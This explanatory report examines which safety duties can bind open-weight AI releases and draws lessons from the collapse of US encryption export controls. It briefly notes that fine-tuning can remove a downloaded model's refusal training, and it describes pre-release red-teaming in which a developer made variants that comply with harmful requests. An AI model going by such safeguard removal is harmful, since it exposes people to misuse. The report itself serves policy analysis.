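# Which safety obligations can bind open-weight AI model releases

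## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Anyone can download, copy and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. A closed model's weights stay with the developer and its partners, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. The best closed models are a matter of months ahead.

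Governments worry about what people could do with open-weight models. A capable model can help its user find software flaws, whether to repair them or to exploit them. With a closed model, regulators can rely on the developer, who can monitor customers' use and shut off the service. A developer that has published the weights can do neither for copies that other people hold. Some legal duties therefore become impossible to perform, while others work about as well as before, and it isn't always obvious which duties are affected.

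### What a download contains

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training material well. The final values hold what the model has learned. Large models have billions of weights. The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have about 117 billion and 21 billion, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

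Running a model takes more than its weights. It also takes the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights), a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on, and some code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only when its developer supplies all of these. The weights are the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without paying for it.

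Users of a hosted model have no access to its weights. They send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), the developer's machines run the model, and only the answer comes back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), but the weights still stay with the developer.

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, and no data has to go back to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this kind of private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with having a model that the provider cannot alter or retire while people rely on it. Private hosting suits a clinic that must keep patient records on its premises, but it also suits someone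 who wants to hide what they use the model for.

Hardware partly limits who can use open-weight models, since some run on a personal device but others need specialised machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and so has a stake in open release.

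### Open-weight and open source

People often call these models "open source", but most are less open than that term implies in software. Source code is the human-readable instructions of a program. Copyright law by default reserves the use of that code to its author, and an open-source licence waives most of those rights. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that openness in software could depend on the source code and its licence alone, whereas an AI system has many more components. The paper counts eight, including the computing power, the training data, the code and the weights. A developer can open any one of them while keeping the rest closed.

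The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, has also written one for AI. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and asks for sufficient information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but described its training data only in general terms. Meta's Llama models have a restrictive licence and were released without training code. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code.

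The weights matter most for safety law because anyone who has them can run the model in private and remove its safeguards, whatever the licence permits and however little the developer discloses about the data. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it does little to stop someone who ignores it, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people modify a model and upload it again. In legislation, it can be unclear whether a lighter regime for "open source" models also covers models that are only open-weight. Nobel and colleagues criticise American policy documents for conflating the two terms and the European Union's AI Act for a similarly crude idea of openness.

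### The controls that a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model has four main controls over how people use it. AISI lists much the same four and says developers permanently lose them on release. The table compares each control before and after release.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | For a copy that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The developer can log requests, look for suspicious patterns and investigate abuse | Lost: the developer sees nothing of how the holder uses it |
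| Refusing customers | The developer can check identities, limit the volume of requests and close accounts | Lost: the holder can run the model at will and pass copies to anyone |
| Updating safeguards | The developer can change a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the new version | Lost: the developer can offer a new version, and the holder can ignore it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Lost: the copy keeps working |

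A case from 2026 illustrates the last row. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Anthropic could carry out this shutdown alone, but if the weights had been on thousands of private disks, it could have closed only its own service.

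The developer loses these controls only over the copies that others run. A company that publishes weights can still sell access to the same model from its own servers, where it keeps every control in the table. Other companies that host the model for customers have the same controls over their own copies. Hosted copies account for a good deal of actual use. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different hosts, were open-weight, and those hosts could have cut off the users sending the requests. However, a person with bad intentions and enough hardware can avoid all such hosts.

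Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this is one safeguard that remains in a downloaded model, because the training is in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can often undo it with a little fine-tuning.

Modifying a published model also weakens any safety assurance the developer originally gave. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how one tested model becomes a family of untested ones. People fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper machines or build it into an agent with access to tools. They then upload the result, and others modify it further. The original safety test covered only the original model, and nobody has to test the modified versions before using them. Each round of uploading also makes it harder to say who is responsible for what.

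### Whom a duty can fall on

A law can impose duties only on a person, not on a file. There are five candidates, and they differ considerably in what they can do.

The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish it. Before publication, the developer has more control over the model than anyone will have afterwards. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope store the weights and let people download them. They can also set terms of service and take models down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere.

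A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a published model and uses or redistributes the result. Modifiers range from large firms to anonymous hobbyists, so a duty may be easy to enforce against some and hopeless to enforce against others. According to Tse and colleagues, European rules make a modifier the legal "provider" of a model once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A deployer runs a model in a product or service, so it can monitor users and close their accounts. When an end user runs a model at home, no deployer can monitor or block the requests, and the law can do little except punish what that person goes on to do.

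One company may fill several of these roles. Z.AI develops the GLM models and also runs them for customers, so it is a deployer too. Responsibility is less clear when the roles are split among unrelated people. If one person removes a safeguard, a second hosts the altered model and a third uses it to do harm, it is unclear who should be accountable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open.

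### When a duty can apply

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release afterward. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the moment the weights become publicly available, and holds that everything done before then matters more because release is irreversible. A duty can apply at four stages, three of which begin before that moment.

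During training, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the data. This has a lasting effect because later users cannot reactivate a capability the model never acquired, though they may still give it the missing information. After training, the developer decides whether to release the weights. This is the time to test the model and estimate its marginal risk, meaning the harm its release would make possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow.

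Releasing a model also involves choices about documentation and about who gets access in what order. In 2026, Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first. It then offered broader access and an API. It waited until it had finished its safety evaluations to publish the full weights, which was the only step it could not reverse.

After release, the developer can still issue warnings and corrected versions, and can study the altered models that people post publicly. Platforms can remove files and deployers can watch their own users, but no one can see all the copies. Tse and colleagues call monitoring at this stage "methodologically underdeveloped", which seems fair.

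### What makes a duty binding

A parliament can write any obligation it likes into a statute. For the obligation to bind an open-weight release in a meaningful sense, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone identifiable owes it. A duty on everyone who passes a file around anonymously falls in practice on nobody.
2. That person can perform it, with the powers they have at the stage when it falls due.
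3. An authority can check whether they performed it.
4. Breach has a consequence, such as a fine or liability for damages.
5. Performance reduces harm, even though no one can recall the copies.

The fifth condition rules out obligations that the others would allow. For example, a law might require developers to attach a warning to their weights. An inspector could check for the warning and fine developers who omitted it, but someone intent on misuse would ignore it.

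Testing before release can meet all five conditions. At that point the developer is known and still holds the only copies of the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* shows that a company can do such testing. Before publishing its model Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave early access to four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, to see what the model could do without its refusals. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines was assessing its own model, but a law could let an authority demand the results or repeat the tests, and penalise a developer that skipped them. Testing would meet the fifth condition, reducing harm, only if a bad result could delay the release.

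Once a model's weights are published, its developer cannot meet a duty to withdraw every copy. The developer can take down its own page and ask platforms to do the same, but it cannot delete or even locate copies on private machines, and an authority could not check whether any remained. The only sure way to comply would be never to publish the weights, so the duty would in effect ban open-weight releases. Nobel and colleagues make a similar criticism of S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They argue that it included obligations after release that developers of open-weight frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) could not have met.

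The United States faced a version of this problem with encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like a set of weights, encryption software is a file that people can copy for almost nothing, that both honest users and criminals want, and that nobody can recall from the internet. The US government tried to control its export, but by the end of the dispute encryption code was freely published and only a few modest duties remained. Weights differ from code in ways that may matter, but because the encryption dispute is over, one can check whether each duty the government tried to impose still applied after the code was published.

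## Why did United States controls on encryption exports collapse?

The controls were originally part of arms law. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department kept a Munitions List of goods that nobody could export without its permission, and until 1996 the list included most encryption meant to keep messages secret. A company that wanted to sell an encrypting email program in France needed a munitions licence, but anyone inside the United States could make, sell or use any encryption there.

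The fullest account of the controls from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of sixteen, thirteen of whom were cleared to see classified evidence. The committee concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which defeats the interception of foreign communications, and to see and influence what American firms were designing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did. Since they sought only to delay the spread of encryption, its eventual spread doesn't by itself prove that the controls failed.

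The State Department could take as long as it wanted over an application and could refuse it without giving reasons. It could ignore foreign availability, meaning that a firm abroad already sold something equivalent, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department kept a less strict list for "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. Exporters of goods on that list got a decision within 120 days and had a right to judicial review, and officials were legally required to consider foreign availability. Software companies therefore wanted their products moved from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

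In 1992, an agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association let mass-market programs move to the Commerce list if they used either of two named ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. A key is a secret number, and the fewer bits it has, the easier it is to guess. The conditions also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. The committee looked for an analytical reason for the 40-bit figure, found none, and suspected a political compromise.

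The limit also weakened products sold in the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption, but foreigners could reach its download site, so the downloadable version had only 40-bit encryption. The download was more convenient, and most Americans used it. Other firms found that marketing and supporting two versions cost too much, so they shipped the weak one everywhere.

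### PGP and the printed page

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. His lawyer, Dubois, described it in *Dubois' correspondence* as a response to a Senate bill with "very disturbing anti-privacy language". In June 1991 someone else posted the program to USENET, a network of discussion groups with readers around the world. Zimmermann had said that nobody should use or download it outside the United States, but this had no discernible effect. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later tried to restrict downloads of a newer version to Americans and also failed. Dubois wrote that Zimmermann could have prevented export only by withholding the program entirely.

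By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. No regulation specified whether the exporter of a program was the person who put it on an American server or the foreigner who downloaded it. The only guidance the National Research Council found was a 1994 State Department letter to one lawyer. The letter suggested that posting might be acceptable if the server admitted only American and Canadian users, or if the file was in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that gave the current name and restricted use to those two countries.

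The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation, so the most famous enforcement action of the period did not settle any legal question. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude that "the Internet is now free for export", according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996).

Meanwhile, people were exporting encryption code in print. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included working source code, and the American edition came with a floppy disk holding the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting both, it allowed the book and refused the disk. The National Research Council's committee found some logic in this. Typing in the code takes work and introduces mistakes, and officials who rely on many small barriers don't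 need any single one to hold. Permitting the disk would also have made it hard to refuse similar software. But the committee conceded that, at such extremes, the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous".

PGP followed the same route. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version to make a working program. Phreak FM (2026) argues that prosecutors avoided a fight over the book because they expected to lose it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. That interpretation is late and partisan, and nobody explained the decision. But when the case closed, critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* were already complaining that people could lawfully ship in print what they could not send electronically.

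### Clipper and key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher while still allowing wiretaps. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. The government adopted the scheme as a voluntary standard in 1994, but manufacturers and users resisted it. The cipher was secret, so outsiders could not check it for flaws. The secrecy also largely ruled out software versions, because a skilled person can work out a cipher from a program that contains it.

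The administration then offered easier exports in return for escrow. In 1995 it proposed to remove software with keys of up to 64 bits from the Munitions List if an approved party held the keys. In October 1996 it announced a plan for a worldwide system of "key recovery", a looser term for arrangements that let someone other than the user retrieve the key. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, saw the plan as another version of Clipper. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) objected that the plan would build a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards, while still leaving international communications exposed.

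People could also evade key recovery by encrypting a message with PGP before passing it to an escrowed system. Investigators who recovered the escrowed key would then find the message still encrypted. The National Research Council made this point about a ban on unescrowed encryption, which it thought largely unenforceable. A product designed for American government access had obvious drawbacks for foreign customers. A federal advisory committee reported in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling buyers that all American encryption had a back door.

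### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton transferred commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. In an accompanying memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data in nonmilitary settings and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. It also repeated that encryption in the hands of international criminals could endanger Americans.

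The move gave exporters much less than they had hoped. Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), set aside the rule that required officials to take foreign availability into account. The president had determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not argue the point in public without revealing secrets. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products but did not have to act on them. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote in licensing disputes. One clause, apparently written with the free-speech lawsuits of the time in mind, stated that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey.

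The Commerce Department moved encryption to the civilian export list in an interim rule published in the Federal Register on December 30, 1996, but still treated it much like a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the rule also eased exports of products with key recovery and products going to financial institutions.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant

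While officials negotiated over key lengths, other people were measuring how secure those lengths were. If a cipher has no mathematical shortcut, an attacker has to try keys one after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and an attacker has to try about half of them on average, so the expected time in seconds to find an *n*-bit key is 2ⁿ⁻¹ divided by the number of keys the attacker can test per second.

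A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find the 40-bit key to a message from Netscape's order form in eight days. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, enough to try them all in 15 days, and found the right one in eight.

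Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that a $400 card with a programmable chip would take five hours on average to find a 40-bit key, at a cost of eight cents per key. A company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find one in under a fifth of a second.

The next step up from 40-bit keys was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys that the US government had adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. The 16 extra bits multiply the work of trying every key by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended making DES easily exportable and expected it to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. Blaze and colleagues were less optimistic, estimating that a firm with $300,000 of custom chips could find a DES key in three hours.

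In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, showed that the more pessimistic estimate was closer to the truth. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second, and won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, compared with 96 days for the contest's first winner in 1997. The machine found the key after searching about a quarter of the possible keys, which was faster than its average of four and a half days, as reported in *The Current State of DES* (1998) in Dr. Dobb's Journal. EFF (1999) announced that in January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers together tested 245 billion keys a second and broke a new message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

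The table applies the formula to those three speeds. The figures are approximate because they don't account for differences in how quickly a machine can test keys for different ciphers.

| Search speed | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key | Average time, 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830,000 keys a second (MIT student, 1996) | 8 days | 1,400 years | 6 × 10²⁴ years |
| 88 billion keys a second (EFF, 1998) | 6 seconds | 5 days | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |
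| 245 billion keys a second (EFF and volunteers, 1999) | 2 seconds | 41 hours | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |

Even the shortest time in the last column is more than a billion times the age of the universe. Yet a 128-bit cipher takes hardly more computing to use than a 40-bit one, as Blaze and colleagues pointed out. Exporters used weak encryption because the rules required it, not because it saved money. By the late 1990s, the encryption they were allowed to export did not protect users from anyone who tried to break it.

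EFF published the machine's full design as a book. It did not post the design online because doing so might have been a crime under the export rules.

### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

In the year that EFF broke DES, the administration relaxed its controls on 56-bit products generally. It also allowed exports of stronger encryption to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to insurers and to some other customers, and it retreated from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 it went much further, announcing that companies would be able to export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism.

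New rules in January 2000 put this into effect and loosened controls on mass-market and open-source software. People could now publish encryption source code on the internet, subject to a few remaining duties. The government had closed its investigation of Zimmermann four years earlier.

### Competing explanations

Ease of copying alone can't explain why the controls collapsed. They lasted eight and a half years after PGP appeared on the internet in 1991, even though, as the National Research Council noted, one floppy disk taken abroad could be used to make any number of perfect copies. Officials were worried about encryption that worked by default in products everyone bought. The council's committee read the Zimmermann case to mean that two good encryption programs abroad were no threat but 20 million might be. In 1996, probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such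 software, but most businesses wanted encryption built into their ordinary programs and backed by a reputable company.

A few American companies, such as Netscape and Microsoft, supplied most of that software. The government could enforce a duty on them in a way it could not on everyone with a copy of PGP, because it could identify and locate the companies, and they had foreign sales to lose. The State Department could even test whether a product complied with the 40-bit rule. It sent the company a key and some data, the company encrypted the data with its product, and officials compared the result with the known answer.

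Foreign competitors threatened this arrangement more directly, because they could sell supported products too. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had been counting encryption products since 1993. It had listed 1,181 worldwide by March 1996, and by December 1997 it had found 656 made outside the United States, in 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries, including at least 167 that used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for that survey.

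Counts like these are weak evidence of what people could actually use. The 1996 committee learned that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for every product on its list but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The committee read some of the brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products. One British product accepted a single character as a key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. The committee doubted that American security products were much better. A government study the same year found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. Later counts are no easier to interpret. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 865 products, just over half the 1,619 that Trusted Information Systems had listed in 1997, although encryption had certainly not become scarcer.

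By 1999 foreign competition was stronger. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in average quality. They also cited Brokat, a German company that began by offering banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms had lost much more than encryption sales.

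The industry's estimates of lost sales were far less solid. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another said that $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year. Part of the difficulty was deciding what to count as a lost sale, since a foreign buyer might never invite an American bid or might choose a rival on price. Official statistics also left out some losses. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but vendors told the Council's committee that they didn't file applications after officials informally warned them they would fail.

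The growth of online commerce probably best explains the timing. From early on, the rules exempted encryption for banking because officials agreed that the world's financial system needed strong protection. This exception was manageable while banks exchanged payments over their own networks. Once shops began taking card numbers over the web, browsers carried payments too, so the reason for the exemption also applied to the mass-market software that the controls were meant to keep weak. For a while the government exempted banks and insurers one group at a time, but this was too slow to keep up with online commerce.

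The controls probably collapsed because ordinary business came to depend on encryption between 1995 and 1999, while students and a nonprofit showed that the exportable kind could be broken. Key recovery, the government's plan for allowing strong encryption without losing access, had also failed to win over its intended buyers. Easy copying and foreign competition explain the timing less well, since copying had been easy throughout the decade and foreign products had been on sale since at least 1993. The evidence for this explanation is partly circumstantial, though the White House itself cited civilian and commercial needs in 1996.

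Lawsuits added pressure, though the early results were mixed. In the spring of 1996, one federal judge held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and another dismissed Karn's challenge over the floppy disk.

### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of the controls had a good argument in 1996. Much of the foreign traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted, and American products dominated the world market, so weakening those products affected almost everyone. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had significantly slowed the spread of encryption. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the council's committee that the controls might also have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it, an effect the FBI presumably welcomed.

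The committee cautioned that major powers designed their own ciphers, which controls on American exports couldn't affect. It also noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, so indifference to security might explain its rarity abroad just as well as the controls did. It thought both were probably partly responsible. Comparing the two markets can't show how much each contributed, because the export rules had weakened the products sold in America too. A delay of several years in mass-market products seems plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much intelligence it produced, and it left everyone whose browser had a 40-bit key less secure.

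Even so, the committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively rather than abolishing them, and keeping some to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. Companies exporting under the easier rules would give the government full technical specifications in confidence. In 2001, the Commerce Department was still defending the remaining controls. It argued that they could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the countries with growing expertise mostly shared American security concerns.

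### Weaknesses that outlasted the rules

Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, the successor to Netscape's SSL. Its designers included weak "export-grade" modes that American companies could legally ship abroad under the export rules then in force. After 2000 exporters no longer needed these modes, but many servers continued to support them.

In 2015 researchers found ways to force modern connections to use export-grade encryption. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) examined how TLS software sets up a connection and exposed an attack known as FREAK. An attacker on the network between the browser and the server changes the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export grade. A server that still supports the old mode sends back a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject this key, but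 some software accepted it without having requested it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker can then factor the key, meaning split a large number into the two primes that produced it, and use the result to read or alter the traffic.

Many servers still offered the old modes, and a server often used one weak 512-bit key for a long time, so an attacker had to factor it only once. Experts had thought the modes harmless because they believed that almost no servers still offered them and that factoring a new number for every connection would be too much trouble, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers had broken such a key for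 about $100. The key belonged to the public website of the National Security Agency, which had advised on encryption export licences in the 1990s. The researchers could insert content into the site but gained no access to the agency's internal network.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. The export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman used 512-bit prime numbers, and many servers shared the same few primes. The researchers did one long calculation for each of two popular primes and could then break, in real time, any connection that used either one. According to Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, 10 per cent of popular websites were vulnerable to FREAK and 8 per cent to Logjam.

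FREAK also depended on programming mistakes, so the export rules were only partly to blame. But the weak modes existed only because of those rules, and Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concluded that they directly harmed people using modern encryption. The government repealed the 512-bit limit in 2000 but couldn't remove the weak code from everyone's servers. In March 2016 researchers announced a third attack of this family, DROWN, to which a quarter of popular websites were vulnerable.

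## Which duties remained once encryption code could be published?

The main duty that the January 2000 rules left for people who publish encryption source code was to email the government the code's internet address. Most publishers haven't had to do this since March 2021. Companies that sell encryption products have more duties. Both groups come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the civilian export rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. President Clinton moved encryption to these rules in 1996.

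### How published code leaves the rules

The EAR apply to almost everything made in the United States or located there. Section 734.3 lists what falls outside them, including published information and software (the publication exclusion). eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text of section 734.7, defines publishing as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Placing a work in a public library, handing it out at an open conference and posting it on a public website all qualify. The author doesn't have to notify anyone, and the exclusion holds for every destination.

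Section 734.7 keeps some files under the export rules even after publication. Since 2020, these have included files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The exclusion for published material also does not cover encryption software, based on the "functional capacity" reasoning in the president's 1996 order.

Section 742.15(b) of BIS's *Encryption items* releases most published encryption from the EAR. Publicly available source code is not subject to the EAR as long as the publisher has sent any notification that the section requires. The code still qualifies if its author charges companies that build commercial products with it. Object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, is also not subject to the EAR when its source code meets these conditions.

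A note to section 734.3 of the EAR, as BIS publishes it, still places printed encryption code outside the regulations and treats code on a disk separately, the distinction at issue in the dispute over Philip Karn's floppy disk. The difference now hardly matters for anyone willing to publish the code online.

### The email and its reduction in 2021

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items*. The rule created a licence exception in section 740.13(e), a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. A publisher had to email the agency the code's internet address, or supply a copy, by the time of export, but did not have to wait for a review or a reply. Only the first export required notification, so people who downloaded and used the code did not have to notify the agency.

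The rule also freed publishers from having to screen the people who downloaded their code, a problem that had troubled Phil Zimmermann and MIT. Posting code for anyone to download would not count as "knowledge" that it was going to a forbidden destination, even though some of it surely would. It remained illegal to knowingly send the code to any of the seven countries then listed as supporters of terrorism.

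Until September 2016, published code was still subject to the EAR, and the exception only authorised its export. BIS then moved the provision to section 742.15, and code was no longer subject to the EAR once its publisher had sent the email.

The email could be very short. Magicsplat's *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software* reproduces one from Ashok Nadkarni, who distributes a Windows version of the programming language Tcl. The email gives a contact name, the product's name, download address and control list number, and the components that use cryptography, with links to their source code. Nadkarni did not have to explain how the encryption worked or who might use it.

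Publishers had to send these emails to both BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA), and had to write again if they moved the code to a new address. The duty covered any source code that used encryption, even if the encryption came from someone else's library. Many publishers never sent the emails. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, described the duty as "often overlooked", particularly by individuals and small companies, and as constitutionally suspect.

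In March 2021 BIS dropped the email notification requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. It kept the requirement for "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, including algorithms that no recognised standards body has adopted and that "have not otherwise been published". Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021) reported that BIS expected notifications about publicly available encryption software to fall by 80 per cent.

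It is unclear how much the remaining duty covers. Posting the source code of a new cipher arguably publishes the cipher, which would then no longer count as non-standard. Goodwin gave the clearer case of open-source code that calls a closed, proprietary encryption tool, where the public can read the code but not the encryption method.

The United States added the email requirement to what it had agreed with its partners. It coordinates its export controls with other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. Those lists exclude software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction, and this exclusion covers encryption software. Copyright alone does not take software out of the public domain in this sense. A member state can therefore leave published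 encryption code uncontrolled, as the United States now mostly does, without departing from the common lists.

### What sellers still owe

A company that builds a product from open-source parts must still follow the export rules. BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* explains that the company has created a new item, which it must assess as a whole. It must then classify the product by deciding which entry on the control list describes it, or ask BIS to do so. Companies can then export most products under a licence exception called ENC. The table simplifies the conditions in BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* and the exemptions that Goodwin describes for mass-market products.

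| Product | What the seller files | Wait before export |
|---|---|---|
| Most mass-market products, such as phones and ordinary apps | Nothing, once the seller has classified the product | None |
| Most other ordinary encryption products, and some mass-market components | An annual self-classification report | None |
| Closed cryptographic libraries, and products with non-standard cryptography | A classification request with technical details | 30 days for many destinations |
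| More sensitive items, such as large network equipment and tools for breaking into networks | A classification request and, for most sales, reports twice a year | 30 days for many destinations, and a licence for some government customers |

The annual report is a spreadsheet. BIS's *Annual self-classification* lists twelve columns, among them the product's name, its manufacturer, its place on the control list and whether it has foreign components. The seller emails the file to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, by February 1 of the following year. The seller needs to report each product only once. If nothing changes in a later year, the seller can write to say so instead.

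A classification request requires more work. The seller answers a technical questionnaire and can export to customers in a group of favoured countries as soon as it has filed. For other destinations, it must wait 30 days and can then export if BIS has not objected. But BIS can pause the waiting period while it gathers more information, and it can tell the seller that the product doesn't qualify for the exception. It can also demand further technical details later and suspend the seller's use of the exception if the seller doesn't answer within 14 days.

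These duties have shrunk too. In 2002 BIS began letting companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, but only after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002). Sellers can now classify most such products themselves. If a company lengthens the keys in a product BIS has already reviewed, it need only certify, before exporting it, that nothing else about the encryption has changed.

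Sellers must normally name the recipients in their twice-yearly sales reports to BIS, but the rules exempt free and anonymous downloads, where the seller has no way to identify the recipients.

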